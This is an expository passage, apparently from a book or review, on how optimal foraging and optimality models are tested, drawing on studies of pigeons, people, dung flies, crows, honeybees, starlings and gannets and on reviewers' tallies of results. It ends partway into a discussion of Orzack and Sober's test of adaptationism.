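A preference for early food, whatever its cause, may also explain why rats and pigeons prefer an unpredictable delay to a fixed one of the same average length. Suppose food keeps half its value to an animal after a delay of 10 seconds, a quarter after 30 seconds and a sixth after 50. A fixed delay of 30 seconds then leaves a quarter of the value, while an even chance of 10 or 50 seconds leaves a third on average, so the animal should prefer the unpredictable delay. In an experiment by Stephens and colleagues, by contrast, honeybees passed up immediate gains when this increased their gains over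 a longer period.

Overvaluing immediate food would also make a bird stay too long in a patch, because the next bite there comes sooner than any food it could get after a trip. This could explain Cowie's result without relying on the energy used in travel. Adding weight to the birds would test this too, as long as it didn't slow them down, because the trip would take more energy but the food would arrive no later.

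### Pigeons on raised platforms

Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, varied the effort of travel by raising the feeding platforms. They put homing pigeons one at a time in an enclosed arena two meters wide, with a platform on each side. Each platform had 30 holes, and each hole held a single pea under a slit cover that hid it from a distance. Both platforms stood on the ground in one arrangement, one was raised to 75 cm in another, and both were raised to that height in the third. The birds had four 20-minute sessions with each arrangement and could move between the platforms as often as they liked.

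Six cameras filmed the birds, and software reconstructed each bird's head position in three dimensions, which let the researchers detect pecks and time each visit. Three of the twelve pigeons would not eat the peas, so the results come from nine birds.

When only one platform was raised, the pigeons always visited the one on the ground first. They took a median of 122 seconds to reach the raised platform, compared with about 10 seconds to reach their first platform when both were raised. They also moved between platforms about ten fewer times per session than in the other arrangements.

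The patch model predicts longer stays when travel takes more time or energy. Consistent with this, a pigeon's chance of leaving at any given moment was 20% lower with both platforms raised than with both on the ground. But every bird met the arrangements in the same order, with both platforms raised last. Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues also found that pigeons became slower to leave as they gained experience within an arrangement, so practice may account for part of the difference that the researchers attribute to height.

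The arrangement with one raised platform produced a much larger effect, but it is harder to interpret. A pigeon on the raised platform was 83% less likely to leave at any given moment than a pigeon in the all-ground arrangement, and less than a quarter as likely to leave as a pigeon on the ground platform opposite. The simple patch model doesn't predict the second difference, because a bird moving back and forth makes the same round trip whichever platform it is on. It should therefore leave both platforms when its rate of gain falls to the same level.

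A pigeon might still benefit from clearing the raised platform in one visit, which avoids a second flight up. Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues suggest something similar but also recognize that height may have made the birds feel safe. Pigeons also often stepped off the raised platforms briefly, usually to recover a dropped pea, and the researchers counted these interruptions as part of a single visit.

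The researchers also dropped 27 of the 108 sessions because a bird had left a platform unvisited. In the arrangement with one raised platform, only four of the nine pigeons had visited it after the first session and six after the fourth. Some of the birds that stayed away may not have realized that the raised platform held food. Others may have judged the flight not worth making, in which case excluding their sessions would remove the strongest responses to the effort of travel.

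Other results suggest that the pigeons responded to falling returns. They left sooner when they had already made more moves between platforms, and they spent 51% of the first ten minutes on the platforms but only 25% of the last ten. They were less likely to leave while pecking quickly.

Pecking was only an indirect measure of intake, though. With both platforms on the ground, the median was 222.5 pecks per session, but there were only 60 peas to eat. Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues did not measure how fast each pigeon was gaining food when it left, or calculate the best time to leave. They also note that two platforms with unlimited return visits violate the model's assumption of many independent patches. The study is therefore a qualitative test of the model, even though the tracking was precise.

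### People against the clock

Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, calculated the best behavior separately for each of their 34 participants, who played a video game in which an astronaut collected coins from treasure boxes. The game had four areas with five boxes each. In a rich area, the first box a player opened held 8 coins, the next 7, and so on down to 4. In a poor area, the number of coins fell from 5 to 1 in the same way.

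Players had either 25 or 50 seconds per game. Some games had four rich areas, while others had two rich and two poor. A free sensor showed players which kind of game it was, but in mixed games they had to find out which areas were rich. Each person played 40 games.

Players took an average of 3.41 seconds to reach and open another box in the same area, and 6.10 seconds to move to a new area and open a box there. These times are enough to work out the best plan for an average player when all the areas are rich. In 50 seconds, the best plan is to open three boxes in each of the four areas, for 84 coins. A player who stays for more boxes has time to visit only three areas and can collect at most 82 coins. In 25 seconds, the best plan is to open three boxes in each of two areas, for 42 coins.

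For each player, Simonelli and colleagues built a decision tree of every possible sequence of choices, using that player's own speeds. They then worked backward from the end of the game to find the choices that would yield the most coins on average. The resulting optimal agent started with only the odds that each area was rich, and updated them after each visit. They did not use the marginal value theorem, because it assumes that foraging continues indefinitely.

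In mixed games, once the players could work out which areas were rich, they became less likely to leave a rich area and more likely to leave a poor one. They earned significantly less than the optimal agent in 50-second games, but not in 25-second games.

The similar scores in the short games do not mean that the players followed the optimal strategy. In mixed games, they left the first area too early when it was rich and stayed too long when it was poor. In the short games, these errors offset each other, so the average number of boxes opened in the first area looked close to optimal. Simonelli and colleagues found that the optimal agent often made extreme choices, such as emptying a rich area in a long game or opening a single box in a poor area in a short one. The players' choices went in the same direction but were less extreme.

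With practice, players moved faster, opened fewer boxes in the first area and collected more coins, but in the last ten games they were still significantly behind the agent. This may be partly because the players had less information. The agent had the exact duration of each action, while the players had to find boxes whose positions changed from game to game.

The players may also have had goals other than collecting the most coins. The experimenters had told them to collect as many as possible, but everyone received a €10 gift card for taking part, so extra coins brought no extra money. Some players may have preferred an easier strategy that scored slightly less. Paying players for each coin would show how much of the gap came from a lack of motivation.

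### What control over payoffs can establish

An experimenter who sets the payoffs can identify what an animal responds to. In the wild, places with more good prey may also differ in their poor prey, predators and competitors. Krebs and colleagues could vary the abundance of good and poor prey separately, so they could attribute the birds' selectivity to the abundance of good prey.

It is harder to draw a conclusion about natural selection from these results. The people in the coin game improved within an hour because they learned a strategy for opening treasure boxes, not because selection had shaped one. The great tits may also have learned how to behave at a conveyor belt, which wild tits never encounter. If so, their success is evidence that they can learn to forage efficiently, an ability that selection may have favored, but it is not evidence that selection favored rejecting poor prey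 in particular.

Poor performance in a laboratory is no easier to interpret, because behavior that wastes food there may be useful elsewhere. Stephens describes an experiment in which Alan Kamil and colleagues gave blue jays a choice between a steady, mediocre source of food and a better one that stopped suddenly after a fixed number of prey. That number was three, six or nine, and it stayed the same for each jay, often for up to two months. The best rule was to count the prey and leave the better source as soon as it ran out.

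The jays instead combined counting with leaving after a run of failures. This wasted some time in the experiment, but Kamil and colleagues argued that it was a safe policy if conditions might change. A jay that simply left after the third item would miss the extra food if the source began to provide nine. The experiment could not show whether such changes are common enough in the jays' natural habitat for the mixed rule to do better than counting alone.

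Kamil has also argued that experimenters usually have to give up some realism to gain control. The pigeons could see both feeding platforms from anywhere in the arena and had no predators to avoid, so the researchers could study the effect of travel separately from those of search and predation. A wild pigeon has to search for food while watching for hawks, so its best leaving time may be quite different.

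These researchers all measured food, choices or time rather than offspring, so we don't know whether the great tits that were choosiest at the belt would have raised the most young in Wytham Woods.

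## Field studies in which costs and benefits are measured

Geoff Parker's currency was eggs fertilized per minute, which is much closer to offspring than food is. In the 1960s, as a student at the University of Bristol, he began studying how long male yellow dung flies copulate, and he later calculated the duration that would maximize this rate. He had to measure the costs and benefits around cow dung, whereas a laboratory experimenter would have set them.

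### How long dung flies copulate

Female dung flies lay their eggs in fresh cattle dung, where males wait to seize the females as they arrive. After copulating, a male stays on the female's back for about 16 minutes and fights off other males while she lays. Most females arrive carrying sperm from earlier matings. The longer a male copulates, the more of that sperm he displaces and the more eggs he fertilizes, but he could spend that time finding another female.

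This is the patch problem with a female in place of a food patch. The equivalent of travel time is the time a male needs to find a female and guard her afterward. Parker estimated this at roughly two and a half hours from field observations.

To measure the gain curve, Parker had to know which male had fertilized which eggs. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*, recalls that he had no genetic markers, so he irradiated some males with cobalt-60. Their sperm still fertilized eggs, but the eggs didn't hatch. When an irradiated male and a normal male mated with the same female, Parker could work out each male's share from the proportion of eggs that didn't hatch. The last male to mate fertilized more than 80% of the remaining eggs on average. By interrupting copulations, Parker also found that each extra minute added less to a male's share than the one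 before.

The marginal value theorem predicts from these measurements that copulation should last 42 minutes, while the observed average is about 36 (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020, *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*). The theorem leaves out what other males do, so modelers account for it by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly all of the population uses it. Such a model predicts 41.5 minutes, so leaving out other males' behavior barely changes the prediction here.

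The remaining gap of six minutes may matter little to the fly. As a rough illustration, suppose that a male who copulates for t minutes fertilizes a share 1 − e^(−t/16) of the eggs, and that he needs 156 minutes to find and guard each female:

| Minutes copulating | Share of eggs fertilized | Eggs per minute, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 87% |
| 36 | 89% | 99.5% |
| 42 | 93% | 100% |
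| 60 | 98% | 96% |

With these numbers, a male who stops at 36 minutes loses only half a percent, so selection against stopping then would be weak. Measurement errors could also explain the gap, since 36 minutes would be the best duration if males needed only 100 minutes to find and guard a female, or if the share of eggs rose about a fifth faster. We therefore can't tell from the average duration whether the model is slightly wrong or the measurements are.

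Differences between males provide a more demanding test. Small males transfer sperm more slowly, and they take longer to find and guard a female because they lose more fights. Both facts imply that they should copulate for longer, and they do. However, an early version of the model predicted much longer copulations than the smallest males have. It assumed that sperm went straight into the female's storage organs. Studies of dissected females and radioactively labeled sperm then showed that sperm first enters another chamber, and that the female's movements carry it into storage. A simulation that included this route predicted durations close to those observed across the whole natural range of male sizes. This correction was based on evidence from the flies themselves, whereas Cowie had corrected his great tit model with an energy cost he had not measured in his birds.

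The test can also provide evidence against a rival currency. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* describes a model in which males maximize their success over a whole day and can run low on sperm. The model predicts that larger males copulate for longer, but Simmons and colleagues report the opposite.

During copulation, a male fly's share of the eggs rises much faster with a virgin, because she has no rival sperm stored. A male who recognized a virgin should therefore stop after about 11 minutes, but males copulate for about as long with virgins as with other females. They may be unable to tell the difference, or they may not fully control the duration. Only about 3% of the females arriving at dung are virgins, so males lose little by treating them like the rest.

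### How high crows drop whelks

Northwestern crows fly up and drop whelks, a kind of sea snail, on rocks until the shells break, then eat them. In 1977 the zoologist Reto Zach watched five pairs do this on Mandarte Island in Canada, according to the conservation organization Audubon. In *Selection and Dropping of Whelks By Northwestern Crows* (1978), Zach reported that the crows took only the largest whelks. They judged size first by sight and then by weight, sometimes picking a whelk up and putting it down again.

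A higher drop is more likely to break the shell but takes more effort. Zach measured this trade-off by dropping whelks himself. A textbook exercise from the publisher Pearson gives the average number of drops needed at each height. Multiplying the two numbers gives the total distance that a crow would have to climb for one meal:

| Height of each drop | Drops needed | Total climb |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 55 | 110 m |
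| 3 m | 13 | 39 m |
| 5 m | 6 | 30 m |
| 7 m | 5 | 35 m |
| 15 m | 4 | 60 m |

If crows minimize the total climb, they should drop whelks from about 5 m. The average height they used was 5.23 m. The match is impressive because a crow that dropped whelks from 2 m would have to climb more than three times as far in total as one that chose 5 m. The test is less precise for heights above 5 m, since a crow that chose 7 m would climb only 17% farther.

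The crows rarely gave up on a whelk before it broke, which also makes sense if earlier drops don't change the chance that the next one will succeed. A whelk worth dropping once is then still worth dropping after any number of failures. Walnuts, however, weaken with repeated drops, and American crows in California drop a nut from lower heights as they keep dropping it. They also use lower heights when many other crows are nearby, presumably because a thief has less time to reach the nut. The total climb doesn't include the risk of theft, so the best height for a crow in a crowd may be lower than Zach's calculation would suggest.

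Climbing takes time as well as energy, so the whelk results don't show whether the birds were saving one, the other or both.

### Energy per second or energy per joule

A honeybee would behave clearly differently to save time than to save energy. Bees carry nectar home in a pouch called the crop, and often leave with it only partly full, even when the flowers are yielding as much nectar as before. In the simple patch model, a bee has no reason to leave while its rate of gain is steady. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, proposed that bees leave early because of the nectar's weight, since a heavier bee uses more energy to fly.

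The researchers trained marked bees from an outdoor hive to visit three artificial flowers 30 m away. Each flower held one microliter of sugar solution, containing about 10 J, and the researchers refilled it after every visit. A sliding cover let them control how long a bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower. Each of the twelve bees had a different average flight time, from about 4 to 50 seconds. A bee needed about 55 flower visits to fill its crop.

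Schmid-Hempel and colleagues compared two currencies. The first was the net energy delivered to the hive per second. The second was efficiency, which is net energy gained divided by energy spent. They assumed that each milligram of nectar raised the cost of flight by about 1%. With average values for the other inputs and 20-second flights between flowers, their equations give these results for a single trip:

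| | Leave after 19 flowers | Leave after 55 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy collected | 191 J | 553 J |
| Energy spent | 17 J | 57 J |
| Duration of the trip, including time in the hive | 869 s | 2,021 s |
| Net energy per second | 0.200 J | 0.245 J |
| Net energy per joule spent | 9.9 J | 8.7 J |

A bee that maximizes its rate should fill its crop, and one that maximizes efficiency should leave after 19 flowers. These predictions differ enough that researchers can distinguish them even with fairly rough data.

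Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made separate predictions for each bee from its own travel, feeding and hive times. The number of flowers the bees visited did not differ significantly from the efficiency predictions but was far below the rate predictions. The metabolic rates came from earlier studies, so the researchers tried doubling and halving them, and efficiency still fit better. But the bees responded less strongly than the efficiency model predicted. As the predicted number of flowers rose from 10 to 30, the fitted number rose only from about 15 to 28.

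A better fit doesn't explain why selection would favor efficiency. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues point to evidence that flying wears bees out, so a worker can fly only so much before it can no longer forage. Suppose a worker has 1,000 J to spend in its life. On the short trips it would bring home a net 9,900 J in about 14 hours, and on the long trips 8,700 J in about 10 hours. The colony gains more from the short trips if its workers wear out before they run out of time, and more from the long trips if time runs out first. The choice between currencies therefore depends on which limit workers reach first, which researchers can investigate without observing how full the bees' crops are.

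*Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) extended the analysis to food at different distances from the hive. But the efficiency explanation has a weak point in its assumption about the energy needed to carry nectar. If flying used the same energy whatever the load, each extra flower would add the same gain for the same energy, and the energy used travelling to and from the hive would be spread over more flowers. Filling the crop would then be best under both currencies. Doubling or halving the extra energy needed to carry the load doesn't test this possibility, because that energy never falls to zero.

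*Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports measurements that challenge the assumption. Among bees carrying the same weight of nectar, those with a faster supply had higher metabolic rates. When the supply was slow, the rate stayed constant during the visit even as the crop filled. Long flights between flowers also slow the supply, and bees in the 1985 experiment carried their smallest loads when those flights were long. If their metabolic rate also stayed constant, efficiency can't explain why they left early.

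In that case, the biologist Josué Núñez may have been closer to the truth. He had suggested that bees return early to exchange information with other workers about where the food is. A model of this would need a currency for the whole colony, since a trip that looks wasteful for one forager could help others find better flowers. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues deliberately left information exchange out of their model to see how much energy alone would explain.

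### Starlings feeding their young

In 1984 Kacelnik compared currencies in wild starlings feeding nestlings. Parents learned to collect mealworms from a feeder that released them at longer and longer intervals during each visit. Kacelnik set the feeder at different distances from the nest. The birds brought back more mealworms per trip when the feeder was farther away, as the marginal value theorem predicts. Several currencies predict this increase, so he compared the load sizes with the exact number each currency predicted.

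The starlings' behavior best matched maximizing what Kacelnik called family gain, the net rate at which parents and chicks together gain energy. Starlings may maximize a rate because a parent can replace the energy it spends by eating more, while its chicks have only a few weeks to grow. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues similarly justify rate models in general on the grounds that each calorie spent brings in another, but they argue that this doesn't hold for worker bees, because foraging uses up a capacity for flight that food can't restore.

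Angerbjörn, Hammarskiöld and Hynge (1984), in *Effects of distance in central place foraging in Starlings*, watched starlings finding their own food. These birds also stayed longer at feeding places farther from the nest, but the observers couldn't measure the amount or quality of the food the birds brought back. The birds may have stayed longer because they were collecting larger loads, or because food was harder to find at the distant sites. Without a gain curve for each site, the model yields no exact prediction to compare with their behavior.

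Kacelnik's feeder removed that uncertainty, but it also replaced the insects and uneven ground that starlings normally deal with. Parker and Zach left the animals' conditions alone and measured the costs and benefits of those conditions in separate experiments. Their results are therefore better evidence about behavior in the places where animals breed and feed. However, as with wild prey, several things vary together. A crowded cowpat, for example, has more males searching for females, more fights and more interruptions.

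### Why gannets lay one egg

North Atlantic gannets, large seabirds that dive for fish, lay only one egg, which is a worse mismatch with prediction than being off by a few minutes or mealworms. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds should lay the number of eggs that leads to the most surviving young, and that this number usually depends on how many chicks the parents can feed. One egg would make sense if gannets could feed only one chick.

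In Scotland in 1962, Bryan Nelson gave some pairs of gannets a second egg or chick of the same age as their own (*Factors Influencing Clutch-Size and Chick Growth in the North Atlantic Gannet*, 1964). Two eggs hatched as successfully as one, and 83% of hatched twins survived to leave the nest, compared with 94% of single chicks. Pairs with twins therefore produced an average of 1.66 fledglings, 76% more than the 0.94 produced by pairs with one chick. The twins were only slightly lighter than single chicks of the same age and took about four days longer to fledge.

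Lack proposed that the environment had changed recently. If food had once been scarcer, selection would have favored one egg, and the gannets might not have had time to evolve a larger clutch. Biologists call this evolutionary lag. It is plausible, since selection takes generations and gannets usually don't breed until they are several years old. But almost any animal's environment has changed in some way, so a researcher could use lag to excuse almost any failed prediction.

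The closely related Cape gannet of southern Africa also lays one egg, and pairs can often raise two chicks if researchers add a second. However, the magazine African Birdlife reports that young Cape gannets are more likely to survive their first year if they are heavy when they fledge. They have to feed themselves as soon as they leave the colony. Peruvian boobies, relatives that fill a similar role off South America, usually lay three eggs but continue to feed their young for months after the chicks fledge.

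This evidence could support Lack, if northern gannets once faced the same conditions and their food supply then improved. But it also suggests that one egg might still be best in Scotland, because Nelson counted fledglings rather than young that survived to breed. Using his figures and ignoring any cost to the parents, one egg would be better if twins were less than 57% as likely as single chicks to survive from fledging to breeding. The small difference in weight makes such a large drop in survival seem unlikely, but only records of the birds' later lives could rule it out.

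Raising a second chick may also reduce what the parents can do later, as with the worn-out bees. Suppose 6% of adult gannets normally die each year. If raising twins every year increased that to 10.6%, the parents would have fewer breeding seasons and produce no more fledglings over their lives than parents that raised single chicks. Nelson saw signs of strain in the adults with twins by the time the chicks fledged. A researcher would have to follow many pairs for years to detect the extra deaths, because the difference is fewer than five birds in a hundred each year. If the extra deaths do occur, the mistake was to use fledglings per season as the currency.

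Maynard Smith discussed the gannets in his 1978 review. He accepted that lag can happen, but held that researchers should invoke it only when they have independent evidence of a change. The gannets' failure to lay two eggs doesn't count as such evidence. Old catch records or surveys might show that fish had become more plentiful around Scotland. Lack's explanation also predicts that northern gannets would fail to raise twins where food had remained scarce. Even if both held up, a researcher would have to show that Nelson's twins survived to breed and that their parents didn't die sooner, since otherwise one egg may already be the best number.

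## What tallies of many tests show

Individual cases like the starlings and the gannets can't show how often optimality models succeed, so several reviewers have counted the results of published tests. In a 1986 book, Stephens and John Krebs, who had led the conveyor-belt experiment, tabulated 125 foraging studies. Stephens reported in 1990 that they had found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits.

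The 11 fits are 9% of the 125 studies, but that figure makes the models' record look worse than it was, because in about 64% of the studies the researchers had not set out to test a quantitative prediction. If all 11 fits came from the remaining 45 or so, the models passed about 24% of their quantitative tests. That is still a poor result, and some of the 11 fits are doubtful because Stephens and Krebs accepted researchers' verdicts on their own data without reassessing them.

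The models did much better when researchers tested only the direction of an effect. Stephens knew of just two exceptions to the prediction that foragers stay longer in a patch when travel between patches takes longer. He thought this might be the most general empirical result from two decades of modeling in behavioral and evolutionary ecology. The prediction that foragers prefer more profitable prey also held in most studies. But experiments consistently contradicted the prediction that foragers either always or never take a given type of prey, and they gave mixed results on whether a prey type's own abundance affects that choice.

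Stephens found this pattern encouraging because the two predictions that held up depend least on the models' exact assumptions. The argument has some force, but part of it came after the fact, since Krebs's great tits had failed to show all-or-nothing acceptance eight years before Stephens published his proof that this prediction was sensitive to the model's exact assumptions.

### Gray against Schoener

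In 1987, Schoener and Gray came to opposite verdicts on this record in chapters of the same book on foraging. Schoener concluded that tests had often verified foraging theory and that ecologists should pursue it further. Gray, in *Faith and Foraging*, considered optimality models dismal failures. Gray also traced the idea that organisms are exquisitely designed back to theologians who had used it to argue for a creator.

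Gray and Schoener disagreed more about the value of the data than about the data itself. Gray found that more than 75% of the relevant studies supported the predicted preference for profitable prey, but dismissed the prediction as trivially obvious. Schoener replied that it had not been obvious to earlier ecologists, who had mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

Schoener's reply shows that the prediction was new, but not that it was hard to satisfy. Larger prey is often more profitable, so an animal that simply prefers the largest item would pass many of these tests. A better test would present, one at a time, a larger item and a smaller but more profitable one. An animal that refuses only the larger item is responding to profitability rather than size. Counting only such tests would do much to settle the dispute.

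Gray also didn't review tests of the patch model, so the count leaves out the prediction with the best record. Stephens, who recounts the exchange, sided more with Schoener, but he was hardly neutral because he had co-written the 1986 book.

### Prey that can escape

Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of diet theory in 2001. Lima, Mitchell and Roth write in *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey* that the review suggests the theory explains at least the basics of what many predators eat, but perhaps not when the prey can move.

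One reason is that mobile prey can escape after a forager meets it. In the worked example for the prey model, a forager should ignore the poorer prey if it meets a better item more often than once every 15 seconds. If half the better prey escape immediately, it should ignore the poorer prey only if it meets a better item more often than once every 7.5 seconds. A researcher who counted encounters instead of catches would wrongly conclude that the forager was accepting too much poor prey.

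Stalking can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the better prey takes 10 seconds to stalk and then escapes half the time. An attack then yields an average of 5 J in 12.5 seconds, or 0.4 J per second. The poorer prey, if it needs no stalking and never escapes, still yields 0.5 J per second.

In models by Lima and colleagues, a prey type becomes more vigilant as the predator attacks it more often, so a predator that specializes makes its favorite food harder to catch. The predator often does better by dividing its attacks between two types, which produces the partial preferences that the simple prey model rules out. The result is theoretical, and Lima and colleagues say almost nothing is known about how real predators choose among prey that defend themselves.

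### Staying too long

Nonacs counted only quantitative tests of the patch model, but also recorded whether animals stayed in patches for more or less time than predicted. In 26 studies, he could compare the animals' stays with the marginal value theorem's prediction. Only three studies matched it. In 19, the animals mostly stayed too long, in two they mostly left too early, and in two they did both about equally. Seven more studies contradicted the theorem without showing whether animals stayed too long or left too early. Tree sparrows, for instance, spent the same average time in patches of every quality.

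If the misses came only from imprecise measurement and random mistakes by the animals, about half the studies should find stays that are too long and half stays that are too short. The chance that at least 19 of 21 would find stays that are too long is then about 1 in 9,000. This calculation assumes the studies are independent, although three of the 19 used pigeons and two used blue jays. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to suggest a common cause, either in the animals or in the way researchers calculate the best stay.

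*Mechanisms of overharvesting in patch foraging* (2017) later described the same tendency in birds, rodents, monkeys and humans. *FoMo* (2026), which proposes a theory of how people search for things by eye, cites a recent review that found the theorem a poor account of human visual behavior.

Nonacs proposed that animals stay too long because the theorem leaves out predators and the animal's energy reserves. In his simulations, the danger in a patch fell during a stay, so moving on was risky. When survival was the only goal, simulated foragers that followed the theorem did 21% as well as those using the best strategy. Making travel safe raised that figure only to 24%, but making the danger within a patch constant raised it to 78%. The fall in danger during a stay therefore mattered much more than the danger of travel.

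The explanation also implies that different predators should have different effects. In Nonacs's hypothetical example, desert rodents avoiding rattlesnakes, which lie in wait, should stay longer in each patch, while those avoiding owls should spend more time hiding.

His list of studies gives this explanation mixed support. Sorting the 26 studies by the animals' likely goal and by setting gives the following breakdown:

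| Likely goal and setting | Stayed too long | Matched | Left too early | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own survival or finding hosts, captive | 15 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Own survival or finding hosts, wild | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raising young or mating, wild | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the simulations, the theorem came closer to the best strategy for parents collecting food for their young, at 78%. The bottom row is consistent with that, but it contains only five studies, three of them on nectar feeders. One of the two early leavers is the dung fly, with its six-minute gap. The top row is harder to explain by predation, because captive animals usually have no predators to avoid. Their caution would have to be a habit inherited or learned elsewhere.

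Energy reserves are easier to manipulate. When Kamil and colleagues fed blue jays before a test, the birds overstayed more. This fits Nonacs's simulations, in which foragers with large reserves generally took more from each patch before leaving. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* may have responded similarly. The optimal stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats began each session near or below these values, then stayed longer as it went on, in some conditions nearly twice as long as was optimal. Fuller stomachs or fatigue could have caused this.

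### Learning what the patches are like

Foragers may also overstay because, contrary to the theorem's assumption, they don't know what else is available. *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (Harhen and Bornstein, 2023) models a forager that has to learn from its own rewards what kinds of patch exist. When it is unsure, it gives less weight to future rewards, which makes leaving less attractive. People's choices in a patch-leaving task were consistent with the model.

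Harhen, Hartley and Bornstein (2024), in *Development of structure inference contributes to age-related differences in exploration*, gave the same task to 252 people aged 8 to 25. Participants dug for gems on planets whose mines gradually ran out, and traveling to a new planet took time. Mines ran out at different rates on the three types of planet. Each new planet had an 80% chance of being the same type as the last, but participants had to discover this for themselves.

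People of all ages stayed too long, and they overstayed more when the type of planet changed. The model predicts this increase because a change creates uncertainty. A constant dislike of travel would not produce the increase, but old expectations might, since someone used to mines that run out slowly could stay too long at one that runs out quickly. Comparing this change with the opposite one would help to separate the two remaining explanations. When people move from mines that run out quickly to ones that run out slowly, old expectations should make them leave too early, while uncertainty should still make them stay too long.

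Older participants overstayed more on rich planets than younger ones. Harhen and colleagues attribute this to a better understanding of the game. In their model, a forager that recognizes several types of planet overstays on the rich ones, while a forager that treats all planets as one type leaves them too soon. The version of the model that allowed for several types best fit 66% of adults but only 51% of children. People who understood the environment better may therefore have been further from the theorem's prediction, so overstaying is not always a sign of ignorance.

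Evidence from other animals is less consistent. In one study on Nonacs's list, parasitoid wasps spent too much time in poor patches but improved with experience, as expected of animals that learn. The rats overstayed more as each session went on, so uncertainty that fades with experience does not explain their behavior well.

### Imprecise timing

Imprecise timing can also lead foragers to overstay. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) reports that leaving times varied widely, as they would if foragers chose partly at random. Leaving too early is usually worse than leaving too late, so a forager with imprecise timing should aim to leave later than the best time.

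In the invented patch from the earlier examples, with 16 seconds of travel, the best stay is 12 seconds. Leaving six seconds early lowers the intake rate by 11%, compared with only 4% for leaving six seconds late. A forager that always misses its intended stay by six seconds, half the time in each direction, therefore gets the highest long-term intake by aiming for nearly 15 seconds. It would overstay by almost three seconds on average, even though it was doing as well as its timing allowed. If this explanation is right, the individuals with the most variable stays should also overstay the most.

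Probably no single cause explains every case. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) found overstaying in some people but not in gerbils, although the experimenters had told the people that searching exhaustively would hurt their performance. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) suggests that several factors probably combine. Experiments that change one factor at a time, as the blue jay study did with feeding, can help separate them.

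### How reliable the counts are

A test provides little evidence about a model if the animals or the experiment violate the model's assumptions. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, examined this problem in birds. The marginal value theorem assumes that a forager searches at random and finds food more slowly as it empties the patch. Dunning knew of no study that had shown birds searching at random or had made them do so.

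Many birds search systematically and avoid places they have already checked. Such a bird may keep finding food at a steady rate until it has covered the whole patch. If the patch is worth searching at all, the bird should usually finish it. A researcher who assumed that the rate declined steadily would predict an earlier departure and conclude that the bird had stayed too long. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a computer to deliver food at a declining rate.

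Violated assumptions can also make a model appear to succeed when it hasn't. Bumblebees start at the bottom of a flower spike, where there is usually the most nectar, and leave before reaching the top. One researcher took this as confirmation of an optimal foraging model. But bees also work upward when experimenters reverse the nectar gradient, and when they are collecting pollen, which is most plentiful at the top. Dunning concludes that the bees were apparently not responding to differences in intake.

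The counts also depend on what reviewers accept as a match. Nonacs did not check the studies' assumptions or calculations. In one bumblebee study, he classed the bees as leaving too early, although the difference from the prediction was not statistically significant. He classed another as a match, although it predicted a range instead of a single number. He counted Cowie's great tits as overstaying, although Cowie reported a fit after including the energy the birds used to travel. A tally would be more reliable if people who did not know how the animals had behaved recalculated every prediction from the original measurements.

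Selective publication could bias the counts too. If researchers were more likely to publish successful tests, the true rate of quantitative success would be even lower than the reviews suggest. This bias would not explain why failed predictions more often involve long stays than early departures, unless long stays were easier to publish. That may be a greater risk for recent studies, because overstaying is now recognized and researchers expect to find it.

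Counting studies by their average result also hides differences between animals, because an average can match the theorem's prediction even when no individual does. In one of the studies that Nonacs classed as showing overstaying, horned lizards feeding at ant colonies stayed close to the predicted time on average, but individual lizards varied widely.

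## Tests that compare individuals as well as averages

When the average matches the prediction but individuals vary widely, as with the horned lizards, the match can be good evidence that selection pushed the animals toward efficient feeding, but it is poor evidence that they feed optimally.

In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), the evolutionary biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a test that separates these two conclusions. They had looked at hundreds of published tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish between the conclusions.

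### Three claims about selection

Orzack and Sober distinguished three claims that a biologist might make about a trait:

- U, for ubiquitous: natural selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- I, for important: natural selection was an important cause of the trait's evolution.
- O, for optimal: natural selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait's evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

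Anyone who accepts O must also accept I, and anyone who accepts I must accept U, but neither step works in reverse.

U can be true without I because of genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene variant is. Drift is stronger in small populations. It overwhelms selection when 2Ns is much less than 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the variant's fitness advantage. When N is 1,000 and the advantage is 0.001%, 2Ns is 0.02. Selection is at work, but a biologist could ignore it and predict the variant's fate just as well. With an advantage of 1%, 2Ns is 20 and selection is important.

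Proposition I can be true without O when inheritance prevents selection from giving every individual the best trait. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have the highest fitness, because one copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious blood disease. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children inherit exactly one. Selection therefore keeps the variant in the population but cannot give everyone a single copy.

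Orzack and Sober define when selection is a sufficient explanation by using a censored model, which leaves out every evolutionary force except selection. Optimality models are censored models. Selection is sufficient if the model's predictions fit the data so well that adding drift, mutation, migration or genetic constraints would not significantly improve the fit. The model can still assume broad limits on the available traits. For example, elephants can't escape predators by flying, but their actual defenses can still be locally optimal.

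Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the thesis that O is true of most traits above the molecular level. By this definition, a biologist is not an adaptationist if they think selection had a large influence on nearly every trait but seldom produced the best available form.

### What each result supports

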